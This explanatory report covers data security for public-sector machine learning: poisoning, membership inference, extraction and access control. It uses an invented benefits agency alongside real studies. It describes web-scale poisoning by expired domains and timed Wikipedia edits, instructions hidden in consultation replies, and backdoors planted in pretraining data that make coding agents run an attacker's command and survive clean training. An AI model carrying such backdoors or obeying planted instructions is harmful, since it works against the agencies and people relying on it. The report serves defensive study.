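# Security of data used by AI systems: poisoning, leakage and access control in public-sector machine learning

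## What data do public-sector machine learning systems use, and who might attack it?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples. A training program can work out rules for detecting fraudulent benefit claims from thousands of past claims and their outcomes, without a person writing those rules. The result is a model, a large set of numbers called parameters that turn an input (a claim) into an output (a score). Public bodies use such models to pick tax returns for audit and to match travellers' faces at the border. Much of the data behind these models comes from people who had no choice about providing it.

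During training, the program feeds the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, called the loss. The records used this way are the training data. After many passes through them, the developer freezes the parameters and uses the model on new cases. Inference data is everything the model then receives or looks up to answer: inputs, prompts (the questions and instructions that users type), retrieved documents, and the logs of all these.

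A machine learning system derives its rules from training examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter the rules. This is the premise of *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies. The model's parameters can also carry traces of the examples, so anyone who can query the model or steal its file may learn something about the people in the training data. Security engineers use "integrity" to mean protection against unauthorised change and "confidentiality" to mean protection against unauthorised disclosure.

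### A benefits agency and its two systems

The running example is an invented benefits agency that pays a few million people and uses two systems, a fraud model and a staff assistant. The fraud model gives each new claim a score between 0 and 1. A caseworker investigates and decides the claims with high scores, and every few months the agency retrains the model on those decisions. The staff assistant is a language model (a program that generates text) bought from a supplier. When an employee asks it a question, a search program looks for relevant passages in the agency's files (guidance, letters, case notes) and passes them to the model with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation.

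The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a similar fraud model in practice. It offers new claimants of Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, an advance on their first payment, and it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024/25. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a model built from the outcomes of past advances estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent, and staff review high-risk requests before paying. DWP retrains the model if its performance drops significantly or if a fairness check finds statistical disparities.

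### The pipeline, stage by stage

The pipeline is the chain of steps from collecting data to retraining a model on it. For the agency, it begins with a form on which claimants give their circumstances, payslips and bank details, and the tax authority adds their earnings. The supplier of the assistant's model has also collected data, mostly text from the public web. A leak at this stage is an ordinary data breach. A false entry is ordinary fraud, but it is also an attack on the model if the person making it wants to change what the next version learns.

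A fraud model also learns from labels, which here are caseworkers' findings of fraud or no fraud. Labels are sensitive because a leaked one reveals that the state suspected somebody. They are also an easy way to damage the model, since a claim that is accurate in every field can still teach it a wrong rule if someone has labelled it incorrectly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats control over labels as a separate capability and calls poisoning without it "clean-label".

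Between collection and training, the records sit in databases, backups and analysts' working copies. An intruder who gets into these can take every claimant's files at once. Tampering with stored records also has wider effects than tampering at the counter, because a single change affects every model the agency later trains on them, and a caseworker probably won't look at the altered record again.

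The agency holds back some records from training to test the finished model. Someone who tampers with these test records can make a bad model look good without changing the model itself. Training produces a parameter file, which may need as much protection as the training records because models sometimes memorise specific records and store them in their parameters. An intruder who can edit the parameters or the training code can corrupt the model without touching the data.

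In use, the fraud model receives live claims and the assistant receives questions and documents. Staff type names and circumstances into their questions, so the logs also hold personal data. The assistant may also show a clerk a passage from a file that the clerk has no right to open. A false memo in the files can compromise the integrity of the assistant's answers the same day, without retraining. Worse, text that an attacker plants in a document can work as a command because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.

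Retraining uses last quarter's claims and decisions as training data, which can make errors permanent. If the fraud model wrongly gives low scores to one kind of claim, caseworkers do not examine those claims and find no fraud in them, so the next training run has no evidence of the mistake. DWP partly addresses this with a measure it adopted to counter human bias. It mixes a random control group in with the high-risk requests it sends to staff, who see no scores and do not know which referrals came from the model. Some wrongly passed requests will appear in the random group, although a rare kind could take a long time to appear.

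### Four attacks on data

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's aims, capabilities and knowledge. Four of these attacks recur throughout the research on data security.

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training data to alter what a model learns. This differs from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly.

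Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This can harm the person the record describes even if nothing else leaks, for instance when the data came from a study of patients with a rare disease.

Model inversion uses a model's outputs to infer unknown attributes of a person or of a typical member of a class. Vassilev and colleagues use the term only for inferring a typical member, such as a representative face for one label in a face-recognition model. They use "attribute inference" for inferring an individual's unknown attributes.

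Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text or records from its training data. Model extraction is a different attack, in which someone queries a model to copy its parameters or build a substitute that performs like it.

The benefits agency's two systems differ in how exposed they are to these attacks. The retrained fraud model learns from claims that caseworkers investigated, so anyone who can show that a claim is in the training data also shows that it was investigated. Extraction is a greater threat to the assistant, because a language model can output whole sentences, while the fraud model outputs a number. But the assistant uses the agency's files only as inference data, unless the agency also uses them for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset). If a clerk gets the assistant to reveal a confidential letter that it only looked up, the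 fault is in the access rules, and no change to the training would have prevented it.

How much an attacker can do depends on what they can see. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the outputs. One with white-box access can also see the model's parameters and, under NIST's strict definition, its design and training data. Gray-box access covers the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues judge black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interface that everyone uses. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up in the worst case.

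A claimant has barely even black-box access to the fraud model, since the claimant sees only whether the money arrives. Every employee has black-box access to the assistant. If the supplier built the assistant on a model with published parameters, anyone has white-box access to that underlying model. Model extraction matters partly because an attacker who has rebuilt a model's parameters can then carry out attacks that require them.

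### Who the attackers might be

Outsiders can add to the sources of training data. Anyone can publish a web page that a model developer later collects, and anyone who is eligible for a benefit, or pretends to be, can submit a form. Vassilev and colleagues nonetheless consider poisoning difficult in the real world, because it takes some control over the training process, and they describe three recorded incidents. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that updated itself from its conversations, and Microsoft took it down in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. In the third incident, someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform so that the malware-checking service VirusTotal would misclassify it. All three systems kept learning from what strangers sent them.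 The agency's fraud model does too, but a caseworker makes a decision on each form before it is labelled.

A supplier of models, code or data can put a backdoor in a model without breaking into the agency's systems, and so can an intruder in the supplier's systems. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, called the trigger, is present. NIST's taxonomy describes designing models that withstand this kind of supply-chain poisoning as a critical open problem.

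Insiders already have access that outsiders would have to steal. A caseworker sets labels, a database administrator can edit stored records, and an analyst can copy the model's parameter file. In November 2022, the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began work on an AI system to detect possible insider threats among users of IRS systems, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The system did not appear in the IRS's AI inventory until June 2025.

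Ordinary users can only query the model, but that is enough for many membership inference and extraction attacks. A clerk with a valid login can ask the assistant about a neighbour, or try many questions to see what the model will reproduce.

### What is different about public bodies

Banks and hospitals face all these attackers too. Public bodies differ mainly in how they get their data and how many people can write to their systems.

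Taxpayers and non-citizen travellers cannot protect their data by refusing to give it to the government, so they depend on the agencies that hold it to keep it secure. GAO's *Inside the IRS's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms that the IRS uses AI to help select tax returns for audit. The IRS's inventory of active AI uses grew from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. A US Department of Homeland Security rule, *Collection of Biometric Data from Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), lets officials require every non-citizen to be photographed on entering or leaving the country.

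The border system also links information that people gave for separate purposes. Its face-matching tools combine passenger information with photographs from passports or visa applications, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Photograph All Non-Americans Entering, Exiting Country*. Because the records are linked, one breach exposes more about each person, and a false entry in one database can affect decisions that rely on another.

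Practically everyone is in a census, so membership inference reveals almost nothing, and the attack that matters is one that recovers the answers people gave. The US Census Bureau ran a large study of whether attackers could reconstruct individuals' data from census statistics. Vassilev and colleagues credit that study with motivating the Bureau to use differential privacy in the 2020 census release. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change a result.

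Governments also keep data for a long time. The Department of Homeland Security may keep border photographs of non-citizens for up to 75 years but deletes those of US citizens within 12 hours, according to Biometric Update's *DHS finalizes rule expanding biometric entry exit to foreign visitors*. A photograph taken in 2026 could still be in storage in 2101, exposed to attacks invented in the meantime. The 12-hour rule for citizens suggests that checking a traveler's face does not require storing the photograph for decades.

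Contractors handle much of this work. The trade outlet FedScoop reports that the department's 2025 AI inventory is the first to list technology from the data-analysis company Palantir, including a tool that uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants. The think tank New America objected in *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* that contractors had supplied the vast majority of the tools in an earlier inventory, and that the department did not state how much access to data those contractors had. Inventories can also omit contractors' tools. GAO found that the IRS had left out several AI tools that it had contracted for to help build criminal cases.

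A public body may report that a system has no external supplier even when it runs on other companies' technology. DSIT's *Consult*, a 2025 public record from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes a tool that sorts the public's replies to government consultations. The department answered "no" when asked whether an external supplier was involved, but the tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o model in Microsoft's cloud. Although the department stated that neither company could see the consultation data or train on it, a security review of such a tool would still have to cover both companies.

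Consultations also accept text from anyone. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that the department's language models have analysed 200,000 responses, over 8 million words, in live pilots. The models propose themes, staff check these against a random sample of responses, and the models then assign the themes to every response. An attacker could hide instructions in a reply, or send thousands of fake replies to shift the count without deceiving the model. Members of the public whom the innovation charity Nesta asked about Consult were not satisfied with the safeguards against manipulation of its model. Manipulation can do more harm when the text concerns a named person. According to Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts*, US immigration officers use commercial language models, through Palantir's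 software, to sort and translate incoming tips, some of them from the public.

Finally, public bodies have to account for their decisions. British departments publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools, and a claimant can appeal if DWP refuses an advance. Every explanation also gives attackers information. A fraudster who knows which features raise a fraud score, for example, knows which answers to change. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the National Audit Office, which audits UK government spending, has pointed to this tension between openness and tipping off fraudsters.

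DWP has mostly chosen secrecy. It withholds seventeen entries from its public record of the advances model, under the section of the Freedom of Information Act that protects law enforcement. These include the model's name, design and training data, and the arrangements for storing and accessing the data, so outsiders cannot judge how well the department protects it. An outside body can still inspect the model privately. IMA (2026), the watchdog for the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, visited DWP, saw data on the model and came away assured that nationality is not a risk factor in it. That visit concerned fairness, so checking the security of the data would require a separate inspection.

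## How does corrupted training data change a model?

Training fits a model's parameters to all its examples together. The training program cannot distinguish planted examples from genuine ones, so a planted example influences the parameters just as a genuine one does.

The crudest attack makes a model worse at everything. Flooding an agency's fraud model with mislabelled claims during training makes it miss fraud and flag honest claimants. The agency will probably notice, because accuracy on its test records falls. Targeted poisoning changes the output only on particular cases, such as one gang's claims. With a backdoor, any claim containing a trigger, such as an odd combination of entries on the form, gets a low fraud score, so the attacker doesn't have to choose the cases in advance. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal either of these attacks, because the test records are unlikely to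 contain the targeted cases or the trigger.

An attacker can poison a model using training data with wrong labels or correct ones. InfoQ's *Understanding ML Model Poisoning* calls deliberate mislabelling "label flipping". In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes only the content of the records. For example, the attacker may alter an image too slightly for the person labelling it to notice.

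### The attacker's problem

Call the clean training data D and the poison P. The attacker picks P from the records they are able to plant. Training then finds the parameters θ that give the lowest loss L on the two together:

θ(P) = the θ that minimises L(θ; D ∪ P)

The attacker has a separate loss, A, which is low when the finished model does what they want. They try to choose the P that minimises A(θ(P)).

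The types of poisoning differ only in A, the loss the attacker tries to minimize. When the attacker wants to ruin the model in general, A falls as errors on clean inputs rise. For targeted poisoning, A measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's preferred output on the chosen cases. For a backdoor, A measures the same thing over all inputs that carry the trigger, and adds the model's ordinary loss on inputs without it so that the model still appears to work normally. An exact solution is hard to find because the attacker would have to retrain the model to evaluate each candidate set of poisoned data, P. In practice, attackers estimate the effect on a smaller model of their own.

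In a much simplified version of the fraud model, the agency scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how irregular it looks, and the model flags every claim that scores above the midpoint between the average honest claim and the average fraudulent one. If 100 honest claims average 20 and the fraudulent claims average 80, the threshold is 50.

Suppose a model flags claims above the midpoint between the average honest claim and the average fraudulent claim. If 100 honest records average 20 and the fraudulent records average 80, the threshold is 50. A fraudster wants a claim of 55 to pass, so an accomplice adds 25 records with the value 100 and labels them honest. The honest average rises to (100 × 20 + 25 × 100) / 125 = 36, the threshold rises to (36 + 80) / 2 = 58, and the claim passes. Fifteen such records would have been enough, raising the threshold to 55.2.

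The attack also lets through other claimants' fraud between 50 and 58, because a one-number model cannot make an exception for one claimant. A model with thousands of parameters can learn a narrow exception while keeping the rest of its rule, which makes precise targeting and backdoors possible.

An attacker who wanted to overwhelm the caseworkers would instead lower the fraud average. Fraud findings are rarer than honest claims, so each one has more effect on its average. If the agency had only 20 fraud findings, adding 20 records with the value 0 and the label "fraud" would halve that average to 40 and lower the threshold to 30. The model would then flag many honest claims.

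Correctly labelled data can have the same effect. If 25 people filed honest claims that looked thoroughly irregular, a careful caseworker would label them correctly, and the threshold would still rise to 58.

### Buying and editing the web

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an outsider with little money could do so.

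Many image datasets are too large or too legally awkward to distribute as files, so their publishers release a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. In this attack, called split-view poisoning, later users download a different picture from the one the publisher saw, with the same caption, so the example is mislabelled even though the attacker never changed the label.

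At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have spent $60 a year on lapsed domains and controlled at least 0.01% of the images in datasets such as LAION-400M and COYO-700M, which each have hundreds of millions of captioned images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or 0.61% of FaceScrub, a much older set of face images in which more of the domains had lapsed. Even smaller shares can affect a model. In one test, a model trained on a copy of LAION-400M with 1,000 images replaced, or 0.00025% of the set, misclassified a chosen image as intended in 60% of cases. In a second test, poisoning made a safety filter label a chosen image unsafe more than 90% of the time.

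Buying an expired domain lets an attacker poison a dataset only if people still download it. To check whether people did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset, served no pictures from them, and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for domains that had changed both owner and pictures since release, as would happen in such an attack. They found only a domain speculator showing advertisements, so they had no evidence that anyone had used the method.

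Attackers can also poison training data through sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but model developers train on snapshots, which Wikipedia takes twice a month, capturing articles in a predictable order. In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot captures it. Volunteers can repair the article afterwards, but the false version stays in the snapshot.

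Carlini and colleagues estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They used past snapshots and the public edit history to predict, to within about half an hour, when each article would be copied into a snapshot, and then calculated how often a bad edit would survive until then. The estimate assumes that the attacker tries every article and meets no resistance, and the researchers expected edit limits and bans to keep a real attacker below it. The NSA and its partners repeat the 6.5% in their 2025 guidance without mentioning those limits. Smaller Wikipedias may be more vulnerable. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, with estimates as high as 25.3%, and multilingual training sets often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

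After the researchers contacted them, the publishers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added a hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that stops matching if the picture changes. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the download program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. This check also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. One 2018 dataset had 2.9 million pictures still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so a user who required matching hashes would have lost more than half of the available pictures. Three large datasets released after the warning had no hashes.

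Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the snapshot problem. In May 2025, however, the NSA guidance still described the snapshots as taken at known times, and recommended that collectors such as Wikipedia randomise their order or hold edits for review first.

These repairs don't work for Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as a source of text. A hash can show that a page hasn't changed since somebody checked it, but nobody checked most of these pages. This affects the agency's staff assistant, which the supplier trained on web text, but not its fraud model, which uses none.

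### Insiders and suppliers

An insider can corrupt training data without controlling any domains or timing the attack well. A caseworker who can close a case as "no fraud" can create the 25 false labels in the example one by one, using the same screens as for normal casework. The NSA guidance therefore tells organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment they take it in.

If the agency pays a contractor to label its scanned letters, any dishonest employee of the contractor can do what the dishonest caseworker can, with less supervision. A bought model is harder still to check, because any poison is in training data that the agency never receives. According to the NSA guidance, bad data also compromises every later model that builds on the affected one.

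Corrupted training data can do more than make a model give wrong answers. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) can make coding agents, which are language models that write and run software, execute an attacker's commands. Katie Paxton-Fear, who teaches security at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned a model with published parameters in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). It is presumably harder to get an agency, or one of its suppliers, to adopt the altered copy.

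### Retraining on what the public sends

Many systems are retrained on data that the public supplies. In a draft outline of security controls, NIST (2026) gives the example of an employer that uses a model to screen job applicants' CVs and updates it after interviews and hires. The applicants write the inputs, and the interviewers in effect supply the labels.

How much protection the labels give depends on how the organisation makes them. The benefits agency trains only on claims that a caseworker has decided. Suppose that, as a short cut, it also labelled as honest every claim that passed without examination. A gang could then file 25 claims at 49, just under the threshold of 50. At the next retraining, these claims would raise the honest average to 25.8 and the threshold to 52.9. If the gang then filed 25 more at 52 and nothing else changed, the following retraining would raise the threshold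 to 55.1, and the claim at 55 would pass. This could happen without anyone inside the agency falsifying a label or any caseworker looking at the gang's 50 claims.

The gang would need to know roughly where the threshold lay, and could learn this by seeing which claims the agency paid without questions. A random control group like DWP's would make this riskier, since staff would receive some of the gang's claims whatever their scores. The NSA guidance says organisations should secure user feedback to the same standard as the original training data, and test the model again each time they add feedback.

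### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The clearest recorded cases are still the Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal. For language models trained on web data, the main suspected source of corruption is propaganda. Confirming this requires showing that a crawler collected the propaganda, that a developer trained on it, and that the model's answers changed as a result, and most public claims do not show all three.

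The best-known suspected source of corrupted training data is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram posts in bulk. Data from the monitoring group CheckFirst show more than 15 million articles on 88 sites by late October 2026, with about 18,000 added each day (Nelly P., *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset*, 2026). In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that the network's articles had reached the training data of leading chatbots, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025).

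A chatbot that repeats a Pravda article may have found it through web search rather than learned it in training. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested two models with web search on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites covered and mainstream media hardly did. Both repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of their answers. This is a problem with inference data, and it would exist even if the training data were clean. Nelly P. notes that some researchers doubt manipulation is the cause and think chatbots cite these sites because nothing better exists on obscure subjects.

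The firmest evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). By November 2025, Common Crawl's web archive held about 40,000 English pages from the Pravda network, up from 37 a year earlier. To test what a model had absorbed, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with published parameters, the openings of known articles and let it continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 piece by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It reproduced nothing from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. DFRLab could not usefully test the Pravda articles because most of them appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

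DFRLab still expects that the Pravda material will "almost certainly" skew future models' answers. Its own Doppelgänger result is a reason for doubt, since those pages were in the archive but left no trace that the test could detect. DFRLab also relies on the finding that 250 documents can compromise a large model, but that experiment planted a narrow backdoor. Changing a model's account of a war that many other pages describe is probably harder. Chance also affects whether a network's text is collected. The pages of Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, reached Common Crawl without their text because they load it with scripts that the crawler does not run.

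Larger counts of Pravda-linked documents deserve more suspicion. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, found nearly 2 million documents from Pravda-linked domains in Common Crawl for 2024 alone, but judged only 2.68% of the documents he identified to be hardcore propaganda. His counts begin in 2013, but the earliest article in CheckFirst's collection dates from June 2023. About two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have established newspapers called Pravda, so he may well have counted a lot of ordinary journalism.

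There is evidence that some groups want to poison models. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of 73 internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian firm under Western sanctions. The documents describe plans for Wikipedia-style sites to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages aimed at Germany. At least three such sites went online before the hosting company blocked them. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that activists opposed to AI have announced similar aims. Neither effort has been shown to affect a model.

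The strongest evidence of an effect concerns ordinary state media. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared an open training set with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. Long passages matched this news in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of the set, and in up to 24% of the documents that mentioned certain political leaders or institutions. Commercial models could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive phrases from the news, which suggests that their developers had trained on it. The researchers also tested the effect of such training directly, which has not been done for the Pravda claims. They trained a small open model further on scripted articles, and after 6,400 of them it answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of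 the time. Unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, so the scripting itself seems to matter.

The experiment shows that such text can shift a small model, but not how much of a commercial model's behaviour comes from the same source. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each of their studies alone has other possible explanations. They call the mechanism similar to data poisoning but believe that the influence so far has been unintended. The Chinese state wrote the text for Chinese readers, and crawlers collected it later. The definition used here requires a deliberate attempt to alter what a model learns, so this is not poisoning, although the effect on the model is much the same.

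The balance of training data can also shift because honest sources leave. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, traced state-run and public broadcasters through a large collection of web text. In English, the share of these broadcasters' pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The exact figures depend on how the outlets are classified, and an older classification gives 33% and 82%. The latest jump happened mostly because independent broadcasters, such as public-service channels, blocked the crawlers. All these broadcasters together made up only 0.19% of English pages in 2025, compared with 17.8% of pages in Uyghur. The fraud model would suffer in the same way if its most regular honest claims went missing, because the honest average would rise and raise the threshold, even though nobody had planted any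 records.

Some developers now filter training data for propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes special filtering of Russian-language text, partly by topic, on the grounds that Russian law suppresses the opposing views that would otherwise balance it. Blocking known propaganda sites is simpler but may miss most of the material. In the Chinese data, Waight and colleagues traced only 12% of the matching documents to a known government or news site, so a blocklist of official outlets would have missed the rest.

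## How much poisoned data does an attack need, and does it survive later training?

Researchers used to describe how much data an attacker could poison as a share of the training data. In a 2024 experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker poison 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the same share means more documents. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, where a token is a word or a piece of one. By that rule, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and 0.1% of those is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison.

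Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by fixing the number of poisoned documents while increasing the size of the models and their training data. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, and trained the two smaller sizes again on half and double that amount. For each of these eight combinations, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data, and trained three models with each number, for a total of 72. The backdoor made a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

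With 250 poisoned documents the backdoor worked at every size, and with 100 it worked at none. The documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, so the poisoned share of the largest model's data was tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model, which was trained on 12 billion tokens. Their share fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest model and the largest, but the attack worked about as well. This may be because larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. That cannot be the whole explanation, because success also stayed about the same when the researchers kept the model's size fixed and changed only the amount of clean data.

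Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a published model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The attack had similar success at poisoned shares between 0.1% and 5%, once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. It needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of examples a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn a backdoor.

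Fine-tuning gave similar results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also planted the language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. For every dataset size, the attack's success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. Ninety examples are 9% of a set of 1,000 but 0.09% of a set of 100,000.

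The number of poisoned examples needed still varies widely between attacks. In GPT-3.5 Turbo it ranged from 20 to 90 when the researchers changed only the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports reliable backdoors from about 23 examples in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 15 or fewer in one with 7 billion. These attacks poisoned an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that developers often train instead of changing the whole model. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments on an agent, in which the number of poisoned examples mattered and their share of the training data did not, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour in one kind of training.

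### Clean training after the attack

After pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers before releasing it. They often also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. An attacker who can only publish web pages needs a backdoor that survives all of these later stages.

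Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakens a backdoor, sometimes slowly. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the attack's success rate fell gradually over at least 1,700 steps of clean training, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. When they put all the poisoned data at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero.

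The researchers also imitated safety training by teaching the backdoored models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 cut it almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But this training directly opposed the planted behaviour, which a real developer would rarely know. The researchers did not put their 72 gibberish models through realistic later training.

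Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked backdoors from pretraining through later training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, mostly web text, of which 0.1% was poisoned. They then trained each model to be a command-line agent, which does tasks by writing commands for a computer to run. This later training used only clean data, including about 144,000 example answers and 9,000 pairs of better and worse ones. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

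They tested two kinds of trigger. One was ordinary text that would appear naturally on the target's computers, so the attacker would not have to do anything once the agent was in use. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. These are the average success rates from three runs, measured after all the clean training:

| Parameters | Ordinary text: at least 1 success in 32 attempts | Ordinary text: single attempt | Rare string: at least 1 success in 32 attempts | Rare string: single attempt |
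|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The averages hide large differences between runs. For the middle model and ordinary text, the 32-attempt figure ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

Hu and colleagues use the 32-attempt measure because a working agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt figure is a better guide to how often any one task would go wrong. Comparing the two also shows how the successes were spread. If every attempt with the rare string had the same independent 1.8% chance in the largest model, the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 attempts would be

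1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44%

The actual share was 10.5%, so the successes clustered on a minority of prompts. On most of the others, the attacker could have made all 32 attempts without success.

Clean training did little to weaken the strongest backdoor. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the 32-attempt success rate with ordinary text was 92.0% after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on comparisons and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poison did not make the models noticeably worse at normal work. After this training, they produced the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of attempts without a trigger.

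Hu and colleagues suggest that their poisoned documents taught the model something like a false fact, which the clean examples never contradicted. That would fit Souly's results, where the backdoor faded fastest when training contradicted it directly. The design of the documents also matters, since a second design at the same 0.1% rate reached only 3.2% in the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger.

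### Comparing the two experiments

Hu and colleagues tested their 4-billion-parameter model and the rare string with poison rates as low as 0.0005%. That is 500,000 of 100 billion tokens, close to the 420,000 in Souly's experiment. At that rate, the finished agent ran the attacker's command in 0.07% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. This was a single run, and in a run with twenty times as much poison the attack succeeded on slightly fewer prompts, 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Both are still above the zero that the researchers measured on the same tasks without the trigger.

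A similar amount of poison therefore produced a dependable backdoor in Souly's experiment and a barely detectable one in Hu's. Hu's models had to learn a specific command and keep it through later training, while Souly's had only to produce gibberish at the end of pretraining. Hu's documents were also shorter, with 500,000 tokens spread over 2,500 of them. When Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents, the attack failed in models of all three sizes. This does not contradict Souly's result, because 250 of Hu's documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, roughly an eighth of Souly's total.

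Hu's main runs cannot show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, because all the runs used 100 billion tokens and the two rose and fell together. In one side experiment, an attack with fewer poisoned documents and a lower share was more successful. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare string. The same size of model, trained on 100 billion tokens with about 500,000 poisoned documents, averaged 4.0%, and its best run reached 9.4%. The 20.8% result came from a single run, so chance may explain it.

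Both teams planted simple behaviours: gibberish, a change of language, a fixed command. Neither tested a backdoor that must adapt to its situation, such as one that writes a different security flaw into each program. The largest models they tested had 13 billion and 4 billion parameters, and leading models are far larger. In Hu's experiment, success rose with model size and did not level off, so the researchers expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but they lacked the resources to check.

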